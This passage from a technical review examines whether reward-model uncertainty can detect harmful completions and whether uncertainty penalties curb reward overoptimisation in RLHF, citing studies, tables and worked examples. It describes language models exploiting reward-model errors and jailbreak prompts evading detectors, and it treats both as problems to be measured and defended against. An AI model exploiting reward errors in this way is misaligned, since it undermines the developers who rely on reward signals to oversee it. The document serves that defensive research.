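Reward uncertainty could have both problems. It might merely follow the reward score, in which case it would add nothing to a threshold on that score. The developer can check this by comparing harmful and harmless completions of the same prompt that have nearly equal scores. Uncertainty might also respond mainly to unusual wording, so a word-frequency classifier is a useful baseline here too. Because that classifier is trained on harm labels, it could outperform uncertainty even if uncertainty contains some information about harm.

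Uncertainty could be useful even if it performs worse overall than a harm classifier, as long as it catches different harms. Suppose a classifier catches 18 of the 30 missed harms with 2,000 flags, and four of the ten caught by uncertainty are not among those 18. Using both catches 22, but with nearly 4,000 flags, so the combination should be compared with the classifier alone at the same number of flags. If the classifier would then catch 21, adding uncertainty catches one more harm.

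Harm classifiers also make confident mistakes, so a second signal could be useful. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) averaged the results of several classifiers over seven benchmarks, including BeaverTails and SafeRLHF. One measure was log loss, which heavily penalises a wrong answer given with near certainty. Always answering "50%" would give a log loss of 0.69. Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter classifier from Meta, averaged 1.69, while the paper's own classifier averaged 0.33. Nobody seems to have shown that reward uncertainty is high on the harms that such classifiers miss.

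### What the existing evidence can support

As of October 2026, there appear to be no published tests of ensemble, Laplace or dropout uncertainty from a reward model as a detector of harm, including tests on BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF, the safety pairs in RewardBench, and the harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF, an older Anthropic dataset. Several studies address related questions.

In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) built an ensemble of three reward models with 8 billion parameters each and measured disagreement as the largest gap between any two members' scores. They propose filtering out uncertain completions to keep language models from learning harmful behaviour. Individual reward models of their design ranked 88% to 91% of RewardBench's safety pairs correctly. The misranked pairs would be a good place to look for disagreement, though some of them test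 whether a model prefers a needless refusal rather than a harmful completion. But the researchers tested the effect of filtering on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, so their finding that low-uncertainty scores are more reliable concerns reward error in general.

The results from Pan and colleagues on PKU-SafeRLHF are weak evidence that uncertainty is related to harm. The reported errors and R² values imply that the true severity ratings have a variance of about 1.15 in a random half of the replies, 0.92 in the half that an ensemble was least uncertain about, and 0.53 in the half that dropout was least uncertain about. The replies with low dropout uncertainty were therefore much more alike in severity than replies in general. The published figures don't show whether most of them are harmless, which would mean that harm is concentrated among the uncertain replies, or severely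 harmful, in which case a filter based on uncertainty would let the worst replies through. Because these models predict severity, they are in effect cost models.

The closest comparison between uncertainty and a harm score comes from a study of content moderation. In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained toxicity classifiers on Wikipedia comments and then applied them to comments on news sites. They compared two ways of choosing comments for human review, one by the highest predicted probability p of being toxic and the other by the highest uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5.

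Choosing comments for review by uncertainty rather than toxicity raised the share that the classifier had got wrong by over 30 percentage points. As the number of reviews grew, though, choosing by toxicity overtook choosing by uncertainty, and this happened sooner on the news sites, where only about 2.5% of comments are toxic. These mistakes can include harmless comments that the classifier marked as toxic, so finding more mistakes doesn't necessarily mean finding more harm.

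Most of the benefit came from looking at comments near the 50% mark, not from ensemble disagreement. The quantity p(1 − p) mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and a single classifier can compute it. On the news comments, one measure of how well uncertainty picked out mistakes was 0.36 for a single classifier, 0.35 for an ensemble of ten and 0.37 for dropout.

Together, these studies make it plausible that reward uncertainty is higher for some missed harmful completions. They don't provide enough evidence to estimate what share of these a detector based on uncertainty would catch, or how many false alarms it would raise.

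### The generator's own uncertainty

Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, tested whether a language model is less certain of its own words when it gives an unsafe reply. They did not use a reward model to measure uncertainty, so their result does not show whether reward-model uncertainty can detect harmful completions. One of their measures was the negative log-likelihood, which is larger when the model assigned its reply a lower probability. Another was semantic entropy, which is calculated by sampling several replies to a prompt, grouping them by meaning and measuring how spread out they are across the groups.

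The experiment used three 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2: the pretrained model, one fine-tuned on example conversations, and one trained with RLHF. The prompts came from AttaQ and AutoDAN, two sets designed to provoke harmful replies. The table gives the AUROC of the negative log-likelihood for detecting unsafe replies.

| Version | Safe replies, AttaQ | AUROC, AttaQ | Safe replies, AutoDAN | AUROC, AutoDAN |
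|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 7.4% | 0.43 | 9.0% | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuned on conversations | 54.1% | 0.44 | 11.5% | 0.68 |
| RLHF | 92.1% | 0.78 | 92.5% | 0.99 |

For the RLHF model, withholding the most uncertain 10% of replies raised the share of safe replies from 92.1% to 95.1% on AttaQ and from 92.5% to 99.4% on AutoDAN. These figures imply that the withheld replies included about 44% of the unsafe replies on AttaQ and 93% on AutoDAN. Catching 70% of the unsafe replies on AttaQ also required withholding 30% of the safe ones. In the earlier example, where 30 of 100,000 completions are harmful, a detector with those rates would flag about 30,000 completions, of which 21 would be harmful.

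The safety labels may explain part of the result. The main figures use keyword rules, which typically count a reply as safe if it contains a stock refusal phrase, though the researchers also report results with Llama Guard. A model trained with RLHF tends to refuse in short, formulaic sentences to which it assigns high probability. Short replies also tend to have a lower negative log-likelihood because it is summed over tokens. The measure could therefore separate refusals from other replies without detecting which replies are dangerous. That would help explain why it fails in the pretrained model, which rarely refuses. It doesn't explain as well why uncertainty did no better than chance in the model fine-tuned on conversations, which gave safe replies to over half of the AttaQ prompts.

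Later work gives further reasons for caution about this signal. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) measured how uncertain a language model is about each next token as it processes a prompt. Average uncertainty was broadly similar for harmless prompts and for jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, but the way uncertainty changed from token to token separated them better. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes a project in which AI systems researched semantic entropy as a jailbreak detector. The initial hypothesis was that semantic entropy would clearly beat simpler measures of consistency. The revised hypotheses were that it would do worse than simple baselines, and that the model's replies would be nearly identical in over 80% of the jailbreaks it missed. A model that gives the same harmful answer every time has low semantic entropy, much as an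 ensemble whose members share an error has low disagreement.

The generator's uncertainty can't replace the reward model's. A fluent set of dangerous instructions may be entirely predictable to a language model even when the preference data leave the reward for those instructions uncertain. The reverse can also happen.

### Borderline content and severe harm

The reward models in an ensemble may disagree mostly about completions that people would also disagree about. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* is about a reward model that can follow different safety policies, since one policy may allow a reply that another forbids. For example, an answer about the maximum safe dose of a painkiller helps a nurse but could also help someone planning an overdose. Reward models trained on data from different raters or under different guidelines would probably disagree about it.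 Nearly every policy forbids instructions for poisoning a neighbour, so the same reward models would agree about those instructions if they recognised them.

The scale also affects how uncertain borderline content looks. Suppose 100 raters each decide whether a completion is acceptable. If they split evenly, the estimated probability has a standard error of 0.05. If only two of them accept it, the standard error is 0.014. Ensemble disagreement measured in probabilities will therefore tend to be higher for the borderline completion. Converting the probabilities to log-odds, the scale of Bradley-Terry scores, reverses the order: the standard error is 0.2 for the even split and 0.71 for the completion that only two raters accept. Whether a developer computes disagreement before or after converting scores to probabilities could therefore change which completions get flagged.

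The measure p(1 − p) has the same bias toward borderline content, but more strongly. It is 0.25 when a classifier gives a comment a 50% probability of being toxic, and 0.02 when the probability is either 98% or 2%. A threat that the classifier confidently misses therefore gets the same uncertainty score as one it confidently detects. Kivlichan and colleagues warn that classifiers can make these confident mistakes when they rely on surface features such as particular words or dialects.

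Borderline completions can use up flags that would otherwise go to severe harms. In the best case of the earlier example, the 2,000 flags caught all ten harms that split the ensemble. If 5,000 harmless but contentious completions split it just as much, the same 2,000 flags would catch only about four of the ten. A test should therefore report recall separately for severe harms, because a detector that finds many rude jokes but no poison recipes could otherwise look successful.

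### Asking which class the doubt concerns

Another approach is to measure only the uncertainty that involves a dangerous outcome. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, propose a way to do this for classifiers that assign a probability to each of several classes. The developer runs an ensemble, or one model many times with dropout or sampled weights. For each class k, this gives a mean probability μ_k and a variance Var(p_k) across the runs. The uncertainty due to class k is

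C_k = Var(p_k) / (2μ_k)

The formula approximates the entropy-based measure of epistemic uncertainty introduced earlier alongside dropout. Near the average prediction, the curvature of entropy in the direction of class k is −1/μ_k, and no terms mix different classes. The approximation is therefore a sum of one term, C_k, for each class.

Dividing by μ_k matters because dangerous classes are usually rare. A probability with a mean of μ_k can't have a variance above μ_k(1 − μ_k). If the mean probability of danger is 1%, the variance is at most 0.0099, however strongly the runs disagree. The corresponding limit on C_k is (1 − μ_k)/2, or 0.495 in this example, so a rare class can still have a large C_k.

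A hypothetical ensemble of classifiers sorts completions into harmless, rude and dangerous. For a crude joke, half of the classifiers assign these classes probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and the other half assign 0.30, 0.69 and 0.01. For an oddly worded chemistry answer, half assign 0.93, 0.05 and 0.02, and the other half assign 0.87, 0.05 and 0.08.

| Completion | C for harmless | C for rude | C for dangerous | Total |
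|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude joke | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0 | 0.081 |
| Chemistry answer | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.0095 |

Flagging by total uncertainty would select the joke, whose total is more than eight times as large, while flagging by the dangerous class would select the chemistry answer.

Toure and Stephens tested the idea on retinal photographs graded for diabetic damage, where missing a serious case can lead to loss of sight. They pooled 39,970 photographs, ran a Bayesian image classifier 30 times on each test image and deferred the most uncertain cases. Among the images the classifier kept, they measured how often it marked a serious case as safe. Averaged over different amounts of deferral, deferring by C for the serious grades reduced this risk by 34.7% compared with deferring by total epistemic uncertainty, and by 56.2% compared with deferring by variance.

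The approximation can fail for rare classes when a few runs give a much higher probability than the rest. Toure and Stephens check for this by measuring how lopsided the probabilities are. When the check fails, they recommend a second score that is high only if a safe class and a dangerous class are both uncertain and runs that give one a higher probability tend to give the other a lower one. They also found that the quality of the sampled models affected the results at least as much as the choice of formula.

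No comparable result exists for harmful text, and an ordinary reward model can't use the formula because it gives a single score rather than class probabilities. A developer would need an ensemble of classifiers trained on harm categories such as those in BeaverTails. That ensemble could single out uncertainty about whether a text is dangerous, but C for the dangerous class would be zero if every member gave a poison recipe the same tiny probability of being dangerous.

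## Lowering the reward where the model is uncertain

With pessimism, the developer lowers each completion's reward according to how uncertain the reward model is about it, then runs best-of-n or reinforcement learning on the lowered rewards as usual. A completion with an uncertain reward can still be favored, but only if its original score is high enough to make up for the reduction. The developer doesn't have to choose a threshold for flagging completions or decide what to do with the flagged ones, as they would with a detector.

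### Three rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning an ensemble's scores into a single reward. Write r₁, …, r_M for the members' scores with prompt offsets removed, r̄ for their mean and s² for their variance. The rules are then:

Mean: r̄

Worst-case: the lowest of r₁, …, r_M

Uncertainty-weighted: r̄ − λ·s²

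The mean rule is not pessimistic. If four members score a completion 0 and the fifth scores it 10, the mean is 2, and optimisation can exploit the fifth member's mistake. The worst-case rule gives 0. It has no setting to tune, and it overrates a completion only if every member does. However, it gets harsher as the ensemble grows, even if the members disagree no more than before. For normally distributed scores, the lowest is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean with five members, 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with a hundred.

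In the uncertainty-weighted rule, λ is how many points of reward the developer will give up to avoid one unit of variance. Some researchers subtract a multiple of the standard deviation instead. Subtracting the variance penalizes slight disagreement very little and strong disagreement heavily, because a standard deviation of 0.1 corresponds to a variance of 0.01, while a standard deviation of 3 corresponds to a variance of 9.

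### A formula that joins the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are limits or approximations of one formula:

r̃ = −β log( (1/M) Σ exp(−r_m/β) )

To derive it, imagine an adversary who can change how much each member counts. The members start with equal weights of 1/M. The adversary chooses new weights q_m, which must sum to one, to make the weighted average score as low as possible, but pays β times the KL divergence from equal weights. The adversary therefore minimises

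Σ q_m r_m + β Σ q_m log(M·q_m)

Let C be the average of exp(−r_m/β) over the members, and define a particular set of weights:

q*_m = exp(−r_m/β) / (M·C)

These are positive and sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r_m = −β log(M·q*_m) − β log C. Putting this into the adversary's objective turns it into

β Σ q_m log(q_m / q*_m) − β log C

The first term is β times the KL divergence between q and q*, which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. The second term doesn't depend on q. So the adversary's best choice is q*, and the lowest value is −β log C, which is the joint formula.

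When β is very large, changing the weights costs too much, so they stay equal and the formula gives the mean. When β is close to zero, changing them costs almost nothing, so all the weight goes to the lowest score and the formula gives the worst-case rule. The uncertainty-weighted rule appears when the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The average of exp(−r/β) is then exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the formula becomes

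r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β)

This is the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β). It is exact for a Laplace approximation with a normally distributed score. The worst-case rule cannot be used with this approximation because a normal distribution has no lowest value.

The β in this formula limits the adversary, while the β in reinforcement learning limits how far the language model moves from the reference policy. Hahami and colleagues set the two equal for simplicity but acknowledge that they can differ.

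Uncertainty alone doesn't justify pessimism. If a developer trusted the ensemble to represent the possible rewards correctly and wanted the highest average reward, the mean rule would be right, because a policy's expected reward depends only on the mean scores. Hahami and colleagues also derive an opposite version of their formula, β log of the average of exp(r_m/β), which raises the reward of uncertain completions. It comes from treating the choice of a completion as Bayesian inference, with no adversary. The case for pessimism is that optimisation tends to favour overrated completions and that the ensemble may not represent its own errors correctly.

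### Ten members and two replies

In a made-up example, an ensemble of ten members scores two replies to the same prompt. Eight members score the suspect reply 2 and the other two score it −2, so its mean is 1.2 and its variance is 25.6/9, or about 2.84. All ten score the plain reply 0.5. The table gives the suspect reply's reward under each rule, with λ = 1/(2β).

| Rule | β = 4, λ = 0.125 | β = 1, λ = 0.5 | β = 0.25, λ = 2 |
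|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Worst-case | −2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Uncertainty-weighted | 0.84 | −0.22 | −4.49 |
| Joint formula | 0.82 | −0.46 | −1.60 |

The plain reply gets 0.5 under every rule, so best-of-n would pick the suspect reply under the mean rule. At β = 1, the adversary has moved 93% of the weight onto the two members that score the suspect reply low, and all three cautious rules would pick the plain reply. At β = 4, only the worst-case rule would reject the suspect reply.

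At β = 0.25, the uncertainty-weighted rule gives the suspect reply −4.49, which is lower than any weighted average of the ten scores could be, since no member scored it below −2. The rule goes that low because it assumes a normal distribution, whose tail extends far below the lowest actual score. If all ten members scored a third reply −3, this rule would rank that reply above the suspect one, while the joint formula would not. Coste and colleagues divide by M instead of M − 1 when computing the variance, which changes −0.22 to −0.08 and −4.49 to −3.92 but doesn't remove the problem.

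The uncertainty-weighted rule also deducts the same amount whether the dissenters score high or low. Suppose eight members score a reply −2 and two score it 2. The variance is still 2.84, so at λ = 0.5 the deduction is 1.42, as before. The joint formula at β = 1 deducts 1.66 when the two dissenters give low scores, but only 0.58 when they give high ones. The larger deduction for low-scoring dissenters is useful if a few members detect a danger that the majority misses.

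None of the rules helps when all the members make the same error. If all ten wrongly give the suspect reply a score of 2, its mean and lowest score are both 2, its variance is 0, and the joint formula gives 2 for any β.

### Penalties on full ensembles

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in the proxy-and-gold design of Gao and colleagues. Their language model had 1.4 billion parameters, and their gold reward model had 7 billion. They used the gold model to label pairs of completions for 46,000 prompts, then trained ensembles of five proxies on those labels. In most experiments, each proxy had 44 million parameters. The proxies in an ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in the starting weights of their output heads and the order of the data. In half of the experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

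In best-of-n with up to 12,500 completions per prompt, all three rules improved the final gold score over the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with correct labels and about 75% with noisy ones. These percentages are hard to interpret because reward scores have no natural zero, so the comparison between rules is more informative. No rule led to overoptimization when the labels were correct. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell with the mean rule, but not with either pessimistic rule. So averaging accounts for much of the improvement, and pessimism helped mainly when the labels were noisy and optimization was strong.

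Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the pessimistic rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with β = 0.01, prevented it without notably lowering the gold reward. With a single reward model and noisy labels, preventing it required a penalty 20 times as large, which substantially lowered the gold reward.

During training with noisy labels, the variance across ensemble members on the language model's output rose about 2.5-fold under the mean rule but only about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 0.1. The penalty therefore kept the language model away from completions on which the members disagreed.

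Pessimistic rules still beat a single reward model when the proxies had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the language model. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and a fifth member usually added little. The wrong labels in this experiment imitate careless or divided raters, not raters who all prefer the same kind of harmful reply. These results may not carry over to other kinds of error, since Eisenstein and colleagues found five shared hacks and no rule clearly beat the mean in Afrin and Shihab's audit.

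### Penalties on cheaper estimates

Yang and colleagues computed a similar penalty from a Laplace approximation over LoRA weights. Their proxy had 70 million parameters, their language model 1.4 billion and their gold model 7 billion. The gold model again labelled the proxy's training data. For each of 1,000 prompts, they sampled 12,500 completions and subtracted either k√Λ or kΛ from each score, where Λ is the Laplace variance and k corresponds to λ. The subscripts in the paper's formulas are swapped, so the reward labelled "var" uses the standard deviation and the one labelled "std" uses the variance.

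With an unpenalised single reward model, the gold score began to fall when n was large. Both penalties improved on this about equally, though the variance penalty may have done slightly better when n was smaller. A plain ensemble also did much better than a single reward model, and an ensemble with Laplace penalties did better still. The paper presents these results as curves, without numerical estimates of the gains. Its conclusion also claims a benefit in reinforcement learning, but the results section covers only best-of-n.

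Zhai and colleagues penalised the standard deviation of the rewards from a diverse LoRA ensemble during reinforcement learning. They argue that the KL penalty is weak where it is most needed. For each sampled completion, the KL penalty is proportional to log(π/π_ref). If the new policy π gives a bad completion a lower probability than the reference policy did, the logarithm is negative and the penalty becomes a small bonus. The KL term then does nothing to offset a reward model that overrates the completion. The uncertainty penalty doesn't depend on these probabilities, so it can still lower the reward.

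They tested the method on Reddit summaries, using a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, a reward ensemble built on a 350-million-parameter model and a 6-billion-parameter gold model. Optimising the ensemble's mean score led to clear overoptimisation, and adding the uncertainty penalty eliminated it across four training seeds. With the penalty, the language model's proxy reward was lower but its gold reward was higher. This comparison is more useful than their comparison with ordinary RLHF because it changes only the penalty, not also the number of reward models.

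Diversity among the adapters seems to have helped detect overoptimized output. With an ordinary LoRA ensemble, uncertainty rose quickly as the KL divergence went from 0 to 50, so it did little to separate good completions from the overoptimized ones that appeared between about 50 and 100. With the diverse ensemble, uncertainty rose more steadily. The diverse ensemble was only slightly more accurate on held-out comparisons. On a conversation task with a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 68.5% for a single reward model, 71.0% for an ordinary LoRA ensemble and 72.0% for the diverse one.

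Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested ensembles of three reward models, using GPT-4 to compare their language model's outputs with those of an older model. In both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the outputs won more often with an ensemble than with a single reward model. But subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the ensemble's mean reward did about as well as using the mean alone.

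On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, the LoRA ensemble scored 4.35 and the ensemble with only separate heads scored 4.20. Each score had a margin of error of about 0.1, so this is weak evidence that adapters are worth the extra computation.

The penalty may have added so little in this experiment because three members give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. The mean alone may also be good enough until optimisation is strong enough to exploit it, and the largest n here was only 200. That corresponds to a KL divergence of at most 4.3, compared with 8.4 in Coste's and Yang's best-of-n experiments.

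A developer can also fine-tune the reward model itself to be pessimistic, instead of adding a penalty to its output. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025), which Hahami and colleagues cite, takes this approach.

### Dividing by the variance

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, use the variance differently. They started from an experiment in which ten reward models gave widely different scores to the same harmless answer about who created Superman. Gopalan (2024) also described this experiment in a conference talk, *Towards Reliable Alignment*. The ten models are output heads on one frozen 2-billion-parameter transformer, so their disagreement comes only from how each head converts a shared embedding into a score.

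The researchers measured this disagreement on RewardBench, first for the preferred completion's score and then for the gap between the two completions' scores. Measuring the gap removes the prompt offset. The scores run from 1 to 20.

| RewardBench category | Mean variance of the score | Mean variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
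| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

A penalty based on raw scores would treat reasoning as about as uncertain as chat, although the members hardly disagree about which reasoning answer is better. Safety has the highest variance in raw scores, but chat has the highest once the offset is removed. These figures don't show whether the members disagreed more about the safety pairs they ranked wrongly, so they don't measure how well disagreement detects harm.

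Banerjee and colleagues want to minimise the risk that optimisation leaves the language model no better than the reference policy. They assume that the reward model's scores equal the true rewards r* plus normally distributed noise with covariance Σ. For a small change of policy in direction v, the estimated gain is then normal with mean r*·v and variance vᵀΣv. It has the wrong sign with probability

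Φ( −r*·v / √(vᵀΣv) )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The probability is lowest when v offers the most true gain per unit of noise. If the errors on different completions are independent, the best direction changes each completion's probability in proportion to (r* − c)/σ², where σ² is the variance of its score and c is an average reward for the prompt, weighted by 1/σ². The true reward is unknown, so their method trains on

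(r − c)/σ²

and keeps the usual KL penalty. The proof covers only small changes of policy and a different kind of limit on them, so it doesn't guarantee the lowest risk for this practical version.

To test it, the researchers trained 20 heads on a 1-billion-parameter transformer. Each run used one head's score as the reward and the other 19 to estimate its variance. For each of three limits on KL divergence, the table gives the share of runs in which the trained model's average gold reward was no higher than the reference policy's.

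| Language model and reward | KL up to 0.5 | KL up to 2 | KL up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, plain score | 15.5% | 20.2% | 37.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B, uncertainty-weighted, λ = 0.1 | 15.7% | 20.3% | 37.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B, divided by variance | 14.8% | 18.7% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain score | 27.7% | 47.2% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, uncertainty-weighted, λ = 0.1 | 26.7% | 46.2% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, divided by variance | 7.0% | 5.8% | 4.7% |

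Dividing by the variance greatly reduced the risk for the larger model, while subtracting it had almost no effect. The subtraction used λ = 0.1, a value from Coste's experiments that may have been too small for these reward models. In simulations, raising λ to 1 gave a higher risk (20% to 33%) than the plain score (16% to 19%). But the simulated errors average zero whatever the variance, so uncertain options are no worse than others and subtracting the variance penalises them needlessly. Subtraction makes more sense if uncertain completions tend to be overrated.

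Division has two drawbacks for catching missed harm. A harmful completion with an above-average score keeps a positive reward after division, however uncertain the score is, whereas a large enough subtraction would make the reward negative. Division also amplifies errors that the ensemble members share. Suppose c is 0.5 and two harmful completions each score 2. If their variances are 3 and 0.1, their rewards become 0.5 and 15, so the completion on which the members agree more gets 30 times the reward of the other.

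### Choosing the size of the penalty

Under the joint formula, λ would be 1/(2β), which can make the penalty very large. With the KL weight of 0.01 that worked well for Coste and colleagues, λ would be 50, so a standard deviation of just 0.2 would lower the reward by 2 points. Coste and colleagues actually used a λ of 0.5 for best-of-n and 0.1 in reinforcement learning. Hahami and colleagues, who report no experiments, suggest that the tuned λ in such studies may be compensating for poorly calibrated variances. For example, if an estimator overstates the variance fourfold, λ should be a quarter of its theoretical value. They also allow the adversary's β to be a multiple of the KL weight, which means λ can again be chosen freely.

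When the penalty is on the variance, a λ chosen for one reward model won't suit another unless their scores are on the same scale. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, so λ must be divided by 10 to keep the same ranking. A penalty on the standard deviation needs no such adjustment, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor as the scores. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of λ worked well, but they tested this only on their own reward models.

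A developer can start by putting the scores on a fixed scale, such as a standard deviation of 1 across completions from the reference policy, and then check the effect of a given λ on pairs of completions whose quality is known. In the ten-member example, the suspect reply leads by 0.7 and has 2.84 more units of variance, so any λ above 0.7/2.84, or about 0.25, reverses the ranking. If most such reversals on real pairs rank the worse completion higher, λ is too high. The developer can then optimise the language model with several values of λ, as strongly as they intend to optimise the final model, and compare the results using a judge that was not involved in training the reward models.

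The ensemble also needs to be large enough to estimate the variance. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the uncertainty-weighted rule over the joint formula for small ensembles, because a single unusually low score can dominate the joint formula when β is small. Their recommendation is reasonable for modest values of λ, but at larger values the rule can produce a reward lower than every member's score. In the simulations of Banerjee and colleagues, dividing by a variance estimated from three members gave a risk of 5.2%, compared with 3.4% when uncertainty was ignored. With five members, the risk fell to 2.3%.

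Too much pessimism makes a language model avoid good answers that are unfamiliar. Zhai and colleagues warn that their penalty may be too conservative about high-quality completions that differ only slightly from the training data. The worst-case rule has a similar problem, since a single member that underrates a good completion can determine its reward. Developers could lower the penalty across the board, or they could reduce the uncertainty itself by collecting more comparisons where the members disagree about good completions.

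Penalising uncertainty can even favour a harmful reply over a good one. Suppose an excellent reply gets a mean score of 2.5 with a variance of 1, while every ensemble member wrongly scores a dangerous reply 2. The mean rule picks the excellent reply, but the uncertainty-weighted rule picks the dangerous one for any λ above 0.5. The penalty lowers only the excellent reply's score, because the members agree about the dangerous reply.

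### What the gold reward model can hide

Most of these studies evaluate the optimised language model with a gold reward model that has something in common with the proxies, which hides some of the errors that matter for harm.

| Experiment | Gold reward model | What it has in common with the proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | It labelled their training data |
| Yang and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | It labelled their training data |
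| Zhai and colleagues, summaries | 6 billion parameters | It labelled their training data |
| Zhai and colleagues, conversations | 3 billion parameters | Part of its training data came from the same Anthropic collection |
| Banerjee and colleagues | AlpacaFarm human-preference model | It learned from the same set of human comparisons |

The earlier decomposition of a proxy's score into q + c + u_m, where c is the error that all the proxies share, shows what such a judge misses. The gold model has an error g of its own, so its score is q + g. The difference between them is

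c − g + u_m

Any part of c that is also in g cancels out. If a language model exploited that part, its proxy reward and gold reward would both rise, and the exploitation would look like an improvement in the experiment.

The gold model can still expose mistakes that the proxies make because they are smaller or have seen less data, so these experiments are good evidence that averaging and pessimism reduce such mistakes. The experiments can't detect mistakes that the proxies inherited from the gold model or from the raters whose judgments it was trained on, which is why Eisenstein and colleagues added PaLM 2 as a judge.

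A judge without this overlap would still have to look for harm. None of the studies in this section counts harmful completions in its main results. Most report gold reward. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report win rates and benchmark scores, and Hahami and colleagues' work is theoretical. Banerjee and colleagues come closest to safety by measuring variance on RewardBench's safety pairs, but that variance describes the reward models rather than the output of a language model trained against them. Average gold reward is a poor substitute for a count even if the gold model detects every harm. If one reply in 1,000 is dangerous and the gold model scores it 10 points lower, the average falls by only 0.01, which a slight improvement in the other 999 replies would offset.

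## Measuring whether pessimism makes rare harms rarer

Rare harms barely change an average. If 1 completion in 10,000 is worth −50 and the rest are worth 1, the harm lowers the average by only about 0.005, which a slight improvement in the other completions would hide.

The average is also an inefficient way to detect the harm. Suppose the values of ordinary completions have a standard deviation of 1, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the harm at the 5% significance level. Comparing the average values of a policy with the harm and one without it would take about 680,000 completions from each, while counting the harmful completions would take about 79,000.

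The only way to tell whether a penalty on uncertainty has made harms rarer is to count them. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows when to expect a reduction.

### When a variance penalty helps

Under that formula, a completion's probability is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Now replace the reward r with the uncertainty-weighted rule r̄ − λv, where r̄ is the ensemble's mean score and v its variance. For a harmful completion h and a safe completion s of the same prompt, the normalising constant Z(x) cancels, and the ratio of their probabilities is

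π(h)/π(s) = [π_ref(h)/π_ref(s)] · exp((r̄_h − r̄_s)/β) · exp(−λ(v_h − v_s)/β)

The first two factors give the ratio without a penalty, so the third factor captures the whole effect of pessimism. This factor is below 1 only if v_h is greater than v_s. Pessimism can therefore make a harmful completion with a very uncertain score more likely relative to a safe one, if the safe one's score is even more uncertain.

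The penalty multiplies each completion's probability by exp(−λv/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. The harmful share of all completions therefore falls only if harmful completions have a lower average multiplier than completions overall, with both averages taken under the unpenalised policy.

In an adverse case with made-up numbers, harmful replies are 0.1% of the reference policy's output and have a variance of 0.1. Safe refusals in an unfamiliar style are 50% and have a variance of 2. The remaining 49.9% are safe replies with a variance of 0.1. All three groups have the same mean score, so optimisation without a penalty leaves their shares unchanged. Let β be 1 and λ be 0.5, the value that the formula of Hahami and colleagues gives for that β. The multipliers are e^(−0.05), or 0.951, for the harmful and ordinary replies and e^(−1), or 0.368, for the refusals. The new harmful share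 is

0.001 × 0.951 / (0.001 × 0.951 + 0.5 × 0.368 + 0.499 × 0.951) = 0.00144

The penalty raised the harmful share from 0.1% to 0.144%. The table compares this with two other cases with the same starting shares.

| Case | Variance of harmful replies | Variance of refusals | Harmful share | Refusal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | any | any | 0.100% | 50.0% |
| Adverse: only the refusals are unfamiliar | 0.1 | 2 | 0.144% | 27.9% |
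| Favourable: only the harm is unfamiliar | 2 | 0.1 | 0.039% | 50.0% |
| Both are unfamiliar | 2 | 2 | 0.056% | 27.9% |

In the last case the penalty nearly halves the harm, but it also removes many of the refusals, which might matter on other prompts.

In the adverse case, a stronger penalty can at most double the harm, because the worst it can do is eliminate the refusals. The increase could be much larger on a prompt that asks for something dangerous, where nearly all the safe replies may be refusals. If refusals were 99% of the output, other safe replies 0.9% and harmful replies 0.1%, eliminating the refusals would raise the harmful share to 10%. A developer should therefore check how uncertain the reward model is about refusals before penalising uncertainty, especially if the preference data contain few of them.

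### Harm that was there before optimisation

When harmful and safe replies score equally, optimisation without a penalty does not raise the share of harmful replies. If the harmful replies instead score 2 points higher than all the safe ones, it raises their share from 0.1% to 0.73% at β = 1. With λ = 0.5 and variances of 2 for harmful replies and 0.1 for safe ones, the penalty lowers the share to 0.29%. This is about 60% less than without the penalty, but still nearly three times the share before training. To bring the share below its original level, λ times the difference in variance must exceed the difference in score, which here requires a variance difference of more than 4.

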